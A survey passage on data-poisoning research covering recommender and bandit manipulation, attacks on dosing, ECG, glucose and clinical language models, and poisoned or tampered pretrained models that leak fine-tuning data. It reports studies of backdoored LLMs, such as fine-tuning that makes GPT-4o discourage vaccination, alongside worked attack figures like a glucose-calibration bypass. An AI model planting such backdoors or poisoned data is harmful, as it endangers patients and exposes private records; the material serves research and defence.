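On the two product datasets, the trigger contributed far more than the choice of lead-in. Without a trigger, random histories that ended with the promoted product raised its exposure by at most 0.1 points, even when they made up 1% of the data. For the short videos, the choice of lead-in mattered more. With 1% fake data, random histories raised exposure by 1.3 points without a trigger and by 9.8 with one, and choosing the lead-in brought the rise to 23 points. In one test, the trigger was a digital caliper and the promoted product was a metal clamp. For a customer who had just viewed the caliper, the attack moved the clamp from outside the recommender's top 50 suggestions to first place.

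This resembles a backdoor, but the attacker doesn't need to supply the trigger after training, because ordinary customers do so whenever they view the popular product. Accuracy for customers who had not just viewed a trigger stayed about the same on the two product datasets and fell slightly for the videos, so a shop that checked only overall accuracy would probably miss the attack. A detector designed for fake accounts did hardly better than guessing, finding at most 1.2% of them when set to flag 1% of honest users.

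The percentages cover only customers who have just viewed the trigger, so they overstate the attacker's total reach. If 2% of visitors had just viewed the caliper, a rise of 36.7 points would put the clamp in front of about 0.7% of all visitors.

It is also unclear how many fake histories it would take to poison a large shop's recommender. The fixed number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found may not apply here, because the histories of the many honest customers who view a popular caliper and then look at something other than the clamp would counteract the attack. With a rarely viewed trigger product, there would be fewer such histories, but the attack would also reach fewer people.

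Sellers can also change the text that describes their products. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines fake accounts with product titles rewritten to imitate those of popular products. The attacker knows neither the language model nor the hidden instructions the shop gives it. To reconstruct the instructions, the attacker generates many candidates, keeps those that best reproduce observed customer choices, and combines and alters them. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on public interactions and the shop's answers to a limited number of queries, and uses it to design the fake accounts' histories. Zhao and colleagues report that the method promotes unpopular products better than earlier attacks. A product's title gives its seller some influence even without fake accounts,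 but changing it is poisoning only if the shop later trains on the text.

### Offers that learn by trial

Shops also use algorithms that learn which offer or advert works best by trying different ones on visitors. These are called bandit algorithms, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The algorithm mostly shows the option with the best average result so far, and occasionally tries another in case it is better. Each result, called a reward, updates the average for the option shown.

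Jun, Li and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) that standard bandit algorithms are vulnerable to an attacker who alters the rewards. The attacker sees which option the algorithm has chosen and can change the reward before the algorithm records it. They leave rewards for their preferred option unchanged and lower the reward for any other option just enough to keep its average below that of the preferred option.

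Suppose offer A earns a shop €1.00 per visitor on average and offer B earns €0.80. The attacker prefers B and cuts each recorded reward for A by about €0.21. The shop therefore treats B as the better offer, and tries A in round t with a probability of only 10/t (and always in the first ten rounds). The expected number of times it tries A in T rounds is about

10 + 10 · ln(T/10)

This comes to about 125 times in the first million rounds and 194 times in the first billion. The attacker's changes add up to about €26 over a million rounds and €41 over a billion, so the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The shop loses €0.20 on nearly every visitor, or almost €200,000 over a million.

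Liu and Shroff showed in 2019 that an attacker can keep the total change to rewards growing only logarithmically without knowing which bandit algorithm the shop uses. But the attacker still has to change rewards that come from other people. An insider or a contractor who runs the shop's tracking software could do this, but a rival or a group of shoppers couldn't. Most visitors buy nothing, and lowering a reward of zero produces a negative sale that a simple check would catch. To avoid this, even an insider would have to delete some real purchases.

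Outsiders can only add visits of their own. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) concerns this kind of attack. Suppose two adverts have click rates μ₁ = 5% and μ₂ = 4%, and the attackers make up a share q of the visitors. They always click on the second advert and never on the first. The second advert appears better when

(1 − q)μ₂ + q > (1 − q)μ₁

which requires q to be just under 1%. The attackers have to keep this up, though, so their effort grows in proportion to the shop's traffic. When they stop, honest visitors soon bring the second advert's average back to 4%, and the shop returns to the first.

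Making the better advert look bad can have a longer-lasting effect. Suppose the shop updates its averages every night, and on the first day the better advert gets 200 honest views and ten clicks. Attackers view it another 200 times without clicking, which halves its average to 2.5%. It would need about 600 more honest views to get back above 4%. If the shop shows it on visit t with probability 10/t, it will get only about 70 views between the thousandth and the millionth visit. The mistake persists because the shop collects too little data on the advert to correct it, just as a lender doesn't discover that it has rejected good borrowers. A shop that always reserved 5% of visits for the advert with the lower average would collect the 600 views in about 12,000 visits.

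### Prices that learn from demand

A shop can treat prices as options in the same way. Suppose 10% of visitors buy a product at €20 and 9% buy it at €25. The shop earns €2.00 per visitor at the lower price and €2.25 at the higher one, so it should learn to charge €25. Now suppose a group of shoppers agrees to buy as usual at €20 but never at €25. If they make up a share q of visitors, revenue at €25 falls to €2.25 · (1 − q) per visitor. The lower price looks better once q exceeds about 11%.

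A rival could send programs that visit the shop and never buy. If these visits are spread evenly over both prices, revenue per visitor falls by the same proportion at each, and €25 still looks better. But if the shop tests its prices in different weeks, the rival can send the programs only in the weeks with the price it wants the shop to abandon. Testing both prices at the same time, with each visitor randomly shown one of them, would prevent this as long as the programs never buy.

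A single buyer may also have reason to mislead a seller. In 2013, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed analysed a buyer who deals repeatedly with a seller that learns from the buyer's responses, as can happen when advertisers buy advertising space. By refusing prices that are worth paying, the buyer can teach the seller to charge less later. They proved that if the buyer values later purchases as much as immediate ones, the seller's losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever pricing algorithm it uses. If the buyer prefers to get the goods sooner, some algorithms can make the losses grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

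An individual shopper has little reason to refuse a purchase just to influence the shop's price, because one refusal among thousands barely changes the price and the shopper goes without the product. The incentive is much stronger for a wholesale customer who buys every week, or for a customer of a shop that sets a separate price for each account. These customers supply most or all of the data used to set their own prices, as a cardholder does for a fraud detector that keeps separate averages for each cardholder.

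### From datasets to a live shop

A public dataset is a fixed record, so it can't show how customers would respond to a poisoned recommendation. In a live shop, their responses can strengthen or weaken the attack. If customers click on the promoted clamp, their genuine visits strengthen its connection with the caliper, and the attacker may be able to stop. If they ignore it, a recommender that trains on clicks will learn to show it less. The offline tests don't show which response is more common.

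Changes in stock also complicate these attacks. eBay removed sold-out items from its recommendation lists, so Yang and colleagues had to choose items with stable supply. A fake connection between two products is useless when either is unavailable, and the season for seasonal goods may end before the system next retrains. On the live services, their fake visits took one to two days to affect the lists.

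Researchers also clean the datasets. Mao and colleagues removed customers with fewer than five interactions and products with fewer than five pieces of feedback, but a live shop has many first-time visitors and new products. This left about 22,000 customers in the book data, so 0.1% was only about 22 accounts. If the required share stayed at 0.05% in a shop with 100 million customers, an attacker would need 50,000 accounts.

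Fraud teams may remove many of those accounts before the shop trains on their data. Mao and colleagues point out that needing fewer accounts doesn't eliminate the cost of registering them or the risk of detection. Attackers can try to avoid detection by buying older accounts or paying real people, as sellers do in the fake-review trade. The offline experiments start with the fake data already in the training set, so their exposure figures are the gains for an attacker whose accounts have all escaped removal.

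## Simulated attacks on medical devices and clinical models

Outsiders can't add records to a hospital's database as easily as they can add clicks to a shop's, so simulated attacks on medical models usually assume an insider, a virus in a hospital's data store, or a dishonest partner in a research project. Medical datasets also tend to be much smaller than retail ones, which gives each false record more weight. Nearly all of these experiments use models that are not in use and do not keep learning, so they are better evidence of what poisoned data can do to a medical model than of how the damage would build up or fade over many updates.

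### Drug doses

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, and the right dose varies between patients. Linear regression can estimate the right dose as a weighted sum of patient characteristics, such as age, other medicines and certain genes.

In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues poisoned such a model using records from a dataset of 5,700 patients. Their attacker copies some patients' records at random and changes each dose to the lowest or highest permitted value, whichever is further from the real one. The attacker then retrains the model on data that includes these false records, calculates how a small change to each one would affect the model's error, and alters it in the direction that increases the error most. The attacker repeats this until the error stops growing.

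The most damaging false patients tend to have extreme characteristics as well as extreme doses. Suppose a hospital predicts the weekly dose from one measurement x, which lies between 0 and 1. It has 90 patients. Half have x = 0.4 and need 25 mg, and half have x = 0.6 and need 35 mg. An attacker adds ten false patients with a dose of zero. The fitted line then recommends these doses:

| False patients | Dose at x = 0.4 | Dose at x = 0.6 |
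|---|---|---|
| None | 25 mg | 35 mg |
| Ten at x = 0.5 | 22 mg | 32 mg |
| Ten at x = 1 | 31.3 mg | 25.6 mg |

Adding false patient records in the middle of the data lowers every dose by 3 mg, while adding them at the edge tilts the fitted line so far that the people who need more warfarin get less.

When false records made up 20% of the training data in the experiment, the dose recommended by LASSO, a common form of linear regression, changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. A 139% increase would raise the median dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. When false records made up 8% of the data, the median change was 75%.

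This attacker knew the model and its training data, but that knowledge mattered little. The attack increased the model's error at least as much when Jagielski and colleagues prepared the false warfarin records using a substitute set of patients. Supplying 8% or 20% of the data would be much harder, and testing the poisoned model on a few trusted patient records would reveal changes of this size.

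Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested a more plausible amount of poisoned data. They set it at 2%, about as much as one dishonest contributor could add, because the warfarin data came from 59 contributors who supplied 1.7% each on average. Their attacker does not know what kind of model the victim uses. The attacker takes a substitute dataset, picks the patients whose doses are closest to one end of the permitted range and moves those doses to the other end, leaving the rest of each record unchanged.

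This simple method also works on flexible models such as neural networks. They can fit a few isolated, extreme records without changing their predictions for ordinary patients, but they can't fit two opposite doses for patients who are otherwise alike.

Across seven types of model, the median error rose by 29%. The share of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by 21%. One type, Huber regression, was almost unaffected because it gives less weight to records far from its predictions.

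Both experiments trained the model on a fixed dataset. A dosing service that retrained every year would give a dishonest clinic a new chance to poison the data each time, but it would also collect more honest records. Neither experiment measured the net effect.

### Devices that adapt to the wearer

Few experiments have poisoned the data a medical device uses to adapt to one person. *SoK* (2024), a review of security risks in healthcare AI, lists only two poisoning studies on patient monitoring. Newaz and colleagues attacked a system that, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), combined ten vital signs, including blood pressure and blood glucose. Shahid and colleagues flipped labels in the training data of wearable devices that recognize what the wearer is doing. In both studies, the attacker already had access to the training data.

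*Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) describes how Shahid's group later developed attacks that alter activity labels only under particular conditions, and extended the work to federated learning. These attacks target models that classify a person's activity, so they don't test what happens when someone enters a false calibration value into a glucose monitor.

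Experiments on glucose devices have mostly falsified readings while the device is in use. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), the attacker breaks into the Bluetooth link between a glucose sensor and a phone app and changes the readings before they reach the app. The app's prediction model then forecasts high blood sugar for a patient whose level is normal or low. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases for some patients. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) used the same kind of attack on models trained for individual patients and on a model trained on all patients' data. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, a phone app overwrote the readings of a commercial sensor connected to a simulated patient.

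None of these attacks changes the model, so its predictions recover once the false readings stop and are no longer in the recent history it uses as input. If the app later retrained the model on the stored readings, the same intrusion would also poison the model.

A false calibration lasts longer. Suppose a monitor converts its sensor signal s into a glucose level by drawing a line through the last two fingertip tests. The patient's true level is 18 · s, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The correct tests would be 90 at s = 5 and 180 at s = 10, but an intruder enters 130 in place of the 90. The monitor now calculates

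glucose = 10 · s + 80

When the patient's level falls to a dangerously low 54, s is 3 and the monitor displays 110, a normal value. The error continues until someone enters a new test result. A monitor that rejected any entry more than 20% above its own estimate would block the jump from 90 to 130. But if each new entry replaced the old one, the intruder could get past this check by entering 108 and then 129.

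This example has only two data points, which makes the attack easy. A device that averaged many calibrations would be harder to shift, but it would adapt more slowly as the sensor ages.

### Heart recordings and scans

*SoK* reports a backdoor experiment on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers used 8,528 recordings from a portable monitor and a neural network that had won a public competition on the same data. The network sorts recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. The trigger was a wave added to the signal for 2% of the recording's length. The attacker wanted the network to classify any recording with this wave as atrial fibrillation, which would cause false alarms.

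With 5% of the training recordings poisoned, the attack succeeded on 97.7% of triggered recordings. Accuracy on clean recordings fell from 85.1% to 83.1%, a drop that a hospital could easily mistake for normal variation. With 1% poisoned, the attack never succeeded.

The attacker in this experiment doesn't know the network's design but can change some recordings before training and during use, for example through a virus in the data store. Someone with that access might not need a backdoor. The 2021 review describes an attack that changed 74% of the correct diagnoses by altering only the recordings under test, which came from the same type of monitor.

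Images can be easier to poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a backdoor in a model trained on PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection of small chest X-rays. It repeated each test five times and compared the results with those of a model trained without poisoned images. The backdoor succeeded 98.9% of the time when 1% of the images were poisoned, and 100% of the time when 10% were. At 10%, however, accuracy on clean X-rays fell below its original level, so an attacker who poisoned 10% instead of 1% would gain almost nothing and risk being noticed.

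Some fields in hospital records, such as a patient's sex and height, should not change during a stay in intensive care, which restricts the attacker's choice of trigger. *SoK* therefore describes a trigger made only of small shifts in measurements that do change, such as blood pressure. The target model predicted from the first 48 hours of records whether a patient would survive. With logistic regression, 1% poison was enough for a 94% success rate. Hospitals can use such predictions to decide who needs attention first, so a false prediction could affect other patients too.

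### Hospitals that train together

In federated learning, hospitals keep their records to themselves, so the coordinator cannot inspect the training data. *SoK* repeats the ECG attack with 100 simulated participants. In each of 100 rounds, a random 20 trained on their own recordings, and the server averaged the results. These are some of the outcomes, in per cent:

| Participants compromised | Poison in their data | Accuracy on clean recordings | Attack success |
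|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70.2 | – |
| 20 | 10 | 63.1 | 22.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| 30 | 10 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| 30 | 40 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 63.9 | 17.0 |
| 50 | 40 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

Success depended mainly on how heavily the compromised participants poisoned their own data, and much less on how many participants were compromised. The second attack in the table succeeded 60% of the time and, if all participants held equal amounts of data, poisoned 8% of all recordings. Without federated learning, poisoning 5% of the recordings had been enough for a success rate of almost 98%. Averaging seems to have weakened the backdoor, although the shared model was also less accurate to begin with. Clean accuracy varied without a clear pattern, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

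Compromising 20 of 100 hospitals would require a large conspiracy or a very widespread computer virus. The experiment doesn't show what a single dishonest hospital could do.

Other federated attacks have worked better. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Based on Frequency Domain Injection* hides the trigger in an image's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns that make it up, where a person is less likely to see it. On photographs of skin lesions, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, and accuracy on clean photographs was 78.0%, compared with 77.8% without an attack. When participants held different mixtures of cases, as real hospitals do, the attack succeeded 99.3% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 75.2%. An ordinary visible patch succeeded just as often, so the advantage of the hidden trigger is that it is harder to notice.

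A participant can also do cruder damage. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* simulates a centre that adds noise to its training scans, which distorts its contribution to a model that turns magnetic resonance images into synthetic CT scans. Some work on federated medical models concerns evasion rather than poisoning. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) altered images to fool a model shared by five simulated institutions. High success rates in such tests don't show how vulnerable a model is to poisoning.

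### Clinical language models

A language model can learn false medical facts from public text, so an attacker does not need access to a hospital's systems. Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated this in the *Nature Medicine* article *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens, the word fragments that it processes, with medical misinformation. The poisoned models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the benchmarks that developers routinely use to test medical knowledge.

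Even 0.001% can be a lot of text, since it amounts to a million tokens in a collection of 100 billion. The experiment is more relevant to companies that build language models than to hospitals, which usually fine-tune an existing model.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, studied poisoned fine-tuning. They first gave a language model real patient notes with malicious instructions, such as to discourage vaccination. They then used the harmful answers to fine-tune other models. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each kind of advice afterwards:

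| Advice | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Get vaccinated | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Take a dangerous combination of drugs | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Have an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| Have a CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Have an X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% |

Standard tests mostly did not reveal the damage. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model poisoned to recommend dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2%, compared with 80.8% after clean fine-tuning. The model poisoned to recommend unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. The anti-vaccination model's score fell from 81.9% to 78.9% on MedQA and from 73.6% to 69.9% on another benchmark, but a hospital might still overlook this drop because it would have no clean copy to compare with.

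These attacks need no trigger, so a tester would easily find the problem by giving the model a few ordinary patient notes and asking about vaccination. The benchmarks did not reveal the problem because their questions covered other topics. A backdoor is harder to find this way. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker tries to plant one in BioGPT, an open biomedical model, with a word as the trigger.

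Yang's attack also needed a large share of poisoned examples. The models that Yang and colleagues tested on benchmarks had been fine-tuned only on poisoned examples. When the team mixed in clean ones, the models gave harmful advice less often. For CT scans and X-rays, the attack's effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. A clinic that let a supplier provide its whole fine-tuning set would be exposed, but an employee who added a few bad examples would probably do much less harm.

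### Whether a few hundred samples are enough

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of dataset size, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. The paper opens with the example of a hospital network whose software misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients because an insider planted 250 images among a million.

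That case is hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues ran no poisoning experiments and took their figures from 41 earlier studies. They say the figures for image models come mainly from variants of general photograph collections such as CIFAR, with some medical images. Those for language models come from standard text datasets, and those for scheduling agents come from simulated environments. Their estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to detect an attack is expert judgement.

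They explain the fixed number by repetition. A model usually goes through its training data three to five times, so it processes 250 poisoned samples 750 to 1,250 times in total. But it processes clean samples just as often, so the poisoned share of the data stays the same, and repetition can't explain why a larger dataset would give no protection. A better explanation, which would also fit Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, is that clean data rarely contains the trigger.

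This explanation doesn't fit the lung-cancer case. If the attack makes the software miss tumours in a whole group of patients, membership of the group acts as the trigger. A dataset of a million images would probably contain many correctly labelled tumours from that group, which would counteract the 250 false images. The attack would be more plausible if the group were very small or the hospital had few scans from it.

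Medical experiments only partly support the claimed range. In the ECG test, the 5% attack poisoned at most 426 recordings, which is within the range, while the 1% attack, which failed, poisoned at most 85. PneumoniaMNIST contains fewer than 6,000 X-rays, so the successful attack there used fewer than 60 poisoned images. These tests show that a few hundred samples or fewer can be enough in a small dataset, but not that the same number would work in a large one, because neither test varied the amount of clean data.

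The size of the dataset matters for a dosing model without a trigger. In the earlier example, ten false patients at x = 1 reversed the doses when there were 90 real ones. With 9,990 real patients, the same ten would have changed each dose by at most about 0.3 mg.

The range is therefore a poor guide to devices. It is far too high for a glucose monitor that calibrates itself on two fingertip tests, since one false value is enough. If a maker retrains a model on readings from a million users, a few hundred false readings would do little general damage. They might be enough to plant a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the attacker would also need a way to produce the trigger in the victim's readings.

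Abtahi and colleagues also describe how outsiders might get false records into a hospital that keeps retraining its models. Between 200 and 500 paid actors would book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe invented symptoms. An AI scribe, software that writes up consultations, would enter these accounts in patient files, which the hospital would later use for retraining. They estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. The scenario has no precedent and they give it a low confidence rating, but it identifies a weakness, since a file can be false even if the scribe records every word correctly.

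### From a wrong output to an injured patient

Most of these experiments end when the model gives a wrong answer, but whether a patient is harmed depends on what happens next. Doctors who prescribe warfarin check how quickly the patient's blood clots and adjust the dose, so a bad recommendation is most dangerous before the first few tests. If a chatbot suggests a dangerous combination of drugs, a doctor and, where there is one, a pharmacist can still catch it. A false alarm about atrial fibrillation will often lead to a second recording. A missed pneumonia may be worse, because nobody has a reason to look again after a reassuring result.

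An automatic insulin pump leaves much less time for a person to step in. With the false calibration described earlier, the monitor displays 110 when the patient's true level is 54. A pump set to a target of 110 would bring the patient's true level towards 54. It could do this through a series of small, ordinary doses, so a limit on the size of each dose would not necessarily prevent it.

Fixed limits help against extreme commands. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices*, simulated an intruder who uses stolen credentials to order a pacemaker to run at 300 beats per minute. A safety filter reduced the command to 140. The filter would treat an order from a poisoned model the same way, although this attack didn't involve poisoning. Even with the filter, the intruder could nearly double the simulated patient's resting rate of 75.

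*GlucOS* (2024), a design for automated insulin delivery, aims to keep users safe even if the prediction model they choose is malicious and can order any dose. It assumes that the glucose sensor's readings are trustworthy. If the sensor's calibration is poisoned, the safety checks rely on the same false readings as the model.

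## Experiments in which poisoning exposes private data or intellectual property

The attacks described so far mostly make a model give wrong outputs, but poisoning can also make a model reveal its training data, even if its outputs are right. A model usually fits the records it trained on slightly better than new ones, and membership inference exploits this difference. The attacker enters a record they already hold, such as a loan application, checks how confident the model is in the correct answer, and guesses whether the record was in the training data. For most records the difference is too small to be useful. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that adding a few false records to the training data can make it much larger.

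### Making one record stand out

The attacker adds mislabelled copies of the suspected record to the training data. Correctly labelled copies would be useless, because the model would then fit the record well whether or not the original was there.

The effect is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the k most similar stored cases. Suppose k is 5, and an attacker wants to know whether a lender has stored a certain applicant's record with the label "repaid". The attacker adds two copies of the application labelled "repaid", two labelled "defaulted", and one near-copy labelled "defaulted". If the real record is in the data, the five nearest cases are that record and the four exact copies, and three of the five are labelled "repaid". If it isn't, the near-copy takes its place, and three of the five are labelled "defaulted". Submitting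 the application once therefore reveals whether the lender has that record, as long as no other stored record is as close.

A single record rarely determines a neural network's output, so Tramèr and colleagues gave all the copies of the target record the same wrong label. Training on the copies pushes the network towards that label, and the real record, if present, becomes an exception with an unusually strong influence. One target was a photograph of a ship. Without poisoning, the network's confidence in the correct label was at least 99.98%, whether or not it had trained on the photograph. With 16 mislabelled copies in the data, its confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if it had trained on the original and at most 2.4% if it hadn't.

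Researchers tested whether an attacker could tell which of 250 CIFAR-10 photographs had been used to train networks, each trained on about 25,000 images. With eight mislabelled copies per target, or about 0.03% of the training set, the attacker identified 59% of the photographs that were in the data, up from 7% without poisoning. In both cases the attacker wrongly identified 0.1% of those that were not. At these rates, given a list of 10,000 people of whom 100 were in a dataset, the attacker would correctly identify 59 people with poisoning and seven without, and wrongly identify about ten either way.

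Ordinary customers' records are normally harder to identify than unusual ones, but the attack removes most of that protection. For the photographs that were hardest to identify, adding four mislabelled copies of each raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43%.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried the attack on a network trained on census-type records of 48,842 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The attacker knew everything in a person's record except their gender. Without poisoning, querying the network was less informative than guessing from general statistics. With 16 mislabelled records, eight for each gender, the attacker correctly identified 30% of the women, up from 1%, again with 0.1% false positives.

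In another test, the attacker supplied half of all the training data, as one of two hospitals might in a joint project, and gave all of its own records the same label. This exposed all of the other party's records to some degree. After the poisoning, the attacker could identify half of them as training data while wrongly flagging only 3% of the records that weren't used in training, instead of 24%.

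Inserting the poisoned records would be the hard part for most outsiders. The attacker needs the target's record, or a close match, and has to plant mislabelled copies of it. At a lender, that could mean borrowing several times with a stranger's details and defaulting. An insider or a data supplier could plant the copies far more easily. A check for near-identical records with conflicting labels should catch the basic attack, which Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) proposes a version that keeps the labels correct and adds subtle triggers to the records instead.

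An operator can also limit how much any single example influences training. With a moderate limit, adding more than one mislabelled copy made the targeted attack less effective, but ordinary membership inference and the attack with half the data still worked. A much stricter limit reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but it also lowered the network's accuracy from 91% to 87%.

### Tampered models

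Many companies download a free pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own data. An attacker who tampers with the model before the download can cause that data to leak without having access to it. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but in both cases the leak happens through later training.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, assumed an attacker with a list of records that a victim might hold. The attacker takes a clean language model, trains it until it has memorized the listed records, and mixes in ordinary text so that it keeps its general abilities. They then publish it. When a victim fine-tunes this model, it retains the listed records that are in the victim's data and tends to forget the others. The attacker queries the finished model and identifies the records that it still predicts well. This table gives the share of the victim's listed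 records that the attacker identified, with 1% false positives:

| Data and fine-tuning method | Clean model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, all parameters | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Clinical notes, all parameters | 2.4% | 93.3% |
| Personal data, LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| Personal data, 8-bit QLoRA | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Personal data, 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by freezing it and training a small set of additional parameters. QLoRA also stores the frozen model at lower numerical precision. Both methods weakened the attack because they change the model less, but the fine-tuned models predicted text slightly less well.

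In the tests that fine-tuned all parameters on personal data, the tampered model predicted ordinary text as well as the clean one, so a company comparing the two would have had no reason to prefer the clean one. However, the experiment favoured the attacker because Wen and colleagues put each personal record into the fine-tuning data ten times. The patients in the clinical notes were also invented, with rare diseases that would make them stand out.

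Under the same main title, Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, went further and recovered records that the attacker had never seen. They built "data traps" into the model, each a neuron that very few inputs activate. Write w for the neuron's weights, b for its bias (a constant added to the weighted sum), η for the learning rate and g for the error signal that reaches the neuron. When a record x activates the trap, training changes the two to

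w′ = w − ηgx and b′ = b − ηg

The attacker knows the neuron's original weights w and bias b, so they can recover the record x by dividing the change in w by the change in b. Training on later records would normally distort this result, so Feng and Tramèr designed the neuron to receive a large positive gradient g. The resulting update lowers the neuron's output so far that no later input activates it, and the record stays in the weights until the end of training.

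This method reconstructed recognizable photographs and almost perfect sentences from fine-tuned models. The attacker had to read the finished model's weights, which a company doesn't reveal if it only offers the model online. With queries alone, the attacker recovered training images only from a small, simple network. Queries were enough, however, to determine without errors whether a particular example was in the training data (membership inference). The traps also reduced accuracy, and one that failed to close could ruin the fine-tuning. The results come from runs where this didn't happen.

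Tampered models weaken differential privacy, a standard defence that limits each record's effect on an update and adds random noise. Adding or removing one record then changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about e^ε, which is almost 3,000 at ε = 8. Developers have accepted such loose limits because they believed real attacks would leak far less. Feng and Tramèr built tampered models that leaked almost as much as the limit allowed, and concluded that such settings are unsafe if the model comes from an untrusted source.

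Neither group had an attack designed for LoRA, and later work is less reassuring for companies. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that an attacker can identify LoRA fine-tuning data more easily by comparing the finished model with the public original, even without any tampering. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers fine-tuning data by tampering with both the pretrained model and the LoRA modules. It is a gradient inversion attack, which works backwards from updates computed during training that an attacker who can only query the finished model doesn't see.

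*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a backdoor in a language model that companies fine-tune together through federated learning. The backdoor adds the same constant to every number that enters a normalization layer. The layer removes the constant when it subtracts the average, so the model's outputs don't change. In theory, a backdoor of typical size could store a few thousand records. It still works if the participants use LoRA, as long as they don't use it on the layer that stores the records.

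*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports the most worrying result for a company that keeps its weights secret. The maker of a free language model can plant a backdoor in it, then extract the queries in a customer's fine-tuning data by querying the customer's model. Larger models leaked more, and under ideal conditions the attacker recovered nearly all the queries word for word. Neither simple detection nor added noise fully prevented the extraction.

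*Forget to Flourish* (2024) criticizes the simplest method, which is to make a model memorize suspected records in advance, because the model then also fits records the victim doesn't hold. That makes them harder to distinguish from the records the victim does hold. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that full fine-tuning restores enough of the difference for the attack, while the lightest forms of fine-tuning don't.

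### What an outsider learns by comparing versions

If a model keeps learning, an attacker can ask it the same questions before and after each update, without poisoning it, and any change in the answers comes from the new data. A model trained only once doesn't allow this comparison because its answers stay the same.

Suppose a lender publishes the average debt of its customers and adds ten customers every month. After nine months the average is €2,000, and after ten it is €2,100. The ten newest customers must therefore owe an average of

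10 · 2,100 − 9 · 2,000 = €3,000

Each new customer makes up a tenth of this figure but only a hundredth of the published average. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) proved in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* that the best test for whether such an average includes a given record depends only on the versions just before and after the update that added it. The test doesn't get weaker as more data arrives, whereas an attacker who sees only the latest version has to detect the record in an ever larger pool.

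Michel and colleagues extended the test to models that learn in small steps. On a simple clothing-image classifier trained with differential privacy, only their test still detected leakage as the number of model versions grew. The exact result no longer holds if a record stays in the data for several updates, as it does at a bank that retrains on a 90-day window. Their strongest test also requires access to the model's parameters and knowledge of when the record might have entered the data.

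An attacker who doesn't know when a record entered or left a model's training data can try to infer the date. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, recorded a model's confidence about a record across a long series of versions, and trained a second network to recognize the changes that occur when a record is added or removed. They give the example of a person who asks an online service about an illness for some months, where the dates alone would reveal when the person was ill.

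The experiments covered three small language models over 80 updates. The new method guessed whether a record was in a given version with an F1 score between 84% and 91%. F1 combines the share of the attacker's guesses that are right with the share of true cases found. Testing each version separately gave between 65% and 82%. On two larger Llama 3 models updated with LoRA, the new method scored between 84% and 95%. These tests assumed that the attacker could query every version and see numerical scores, not just answers.

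Some providers keep old versions of a model available, which makes it easy to compare them with newer ones. Withdrawing them would help only against attackers who start late, since anyone can save the model's answers to a fixed list of questions each month. Fu and colleagues found that hiding the scores, adding differential privacy or randomly switching off parts of the network during training reduced the leak, but often made the model less accurate. The best size for an update is unclear. In Michel's average, a larger batch hides each record better, but Fu's attack worked better with larger updates because they changed the model more.

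*Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) cites earlier findings that leakage increases when new data differs sharply from old data, and that attackers can reconstruct some of the text used in an update. In one of its examples, which is awkward for privacy law, removing a person's record at their request can expose them more if an attacker has the model versions from before and after the removal. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022) had already set up the basic experiment for one update, several updates and a change in the data.

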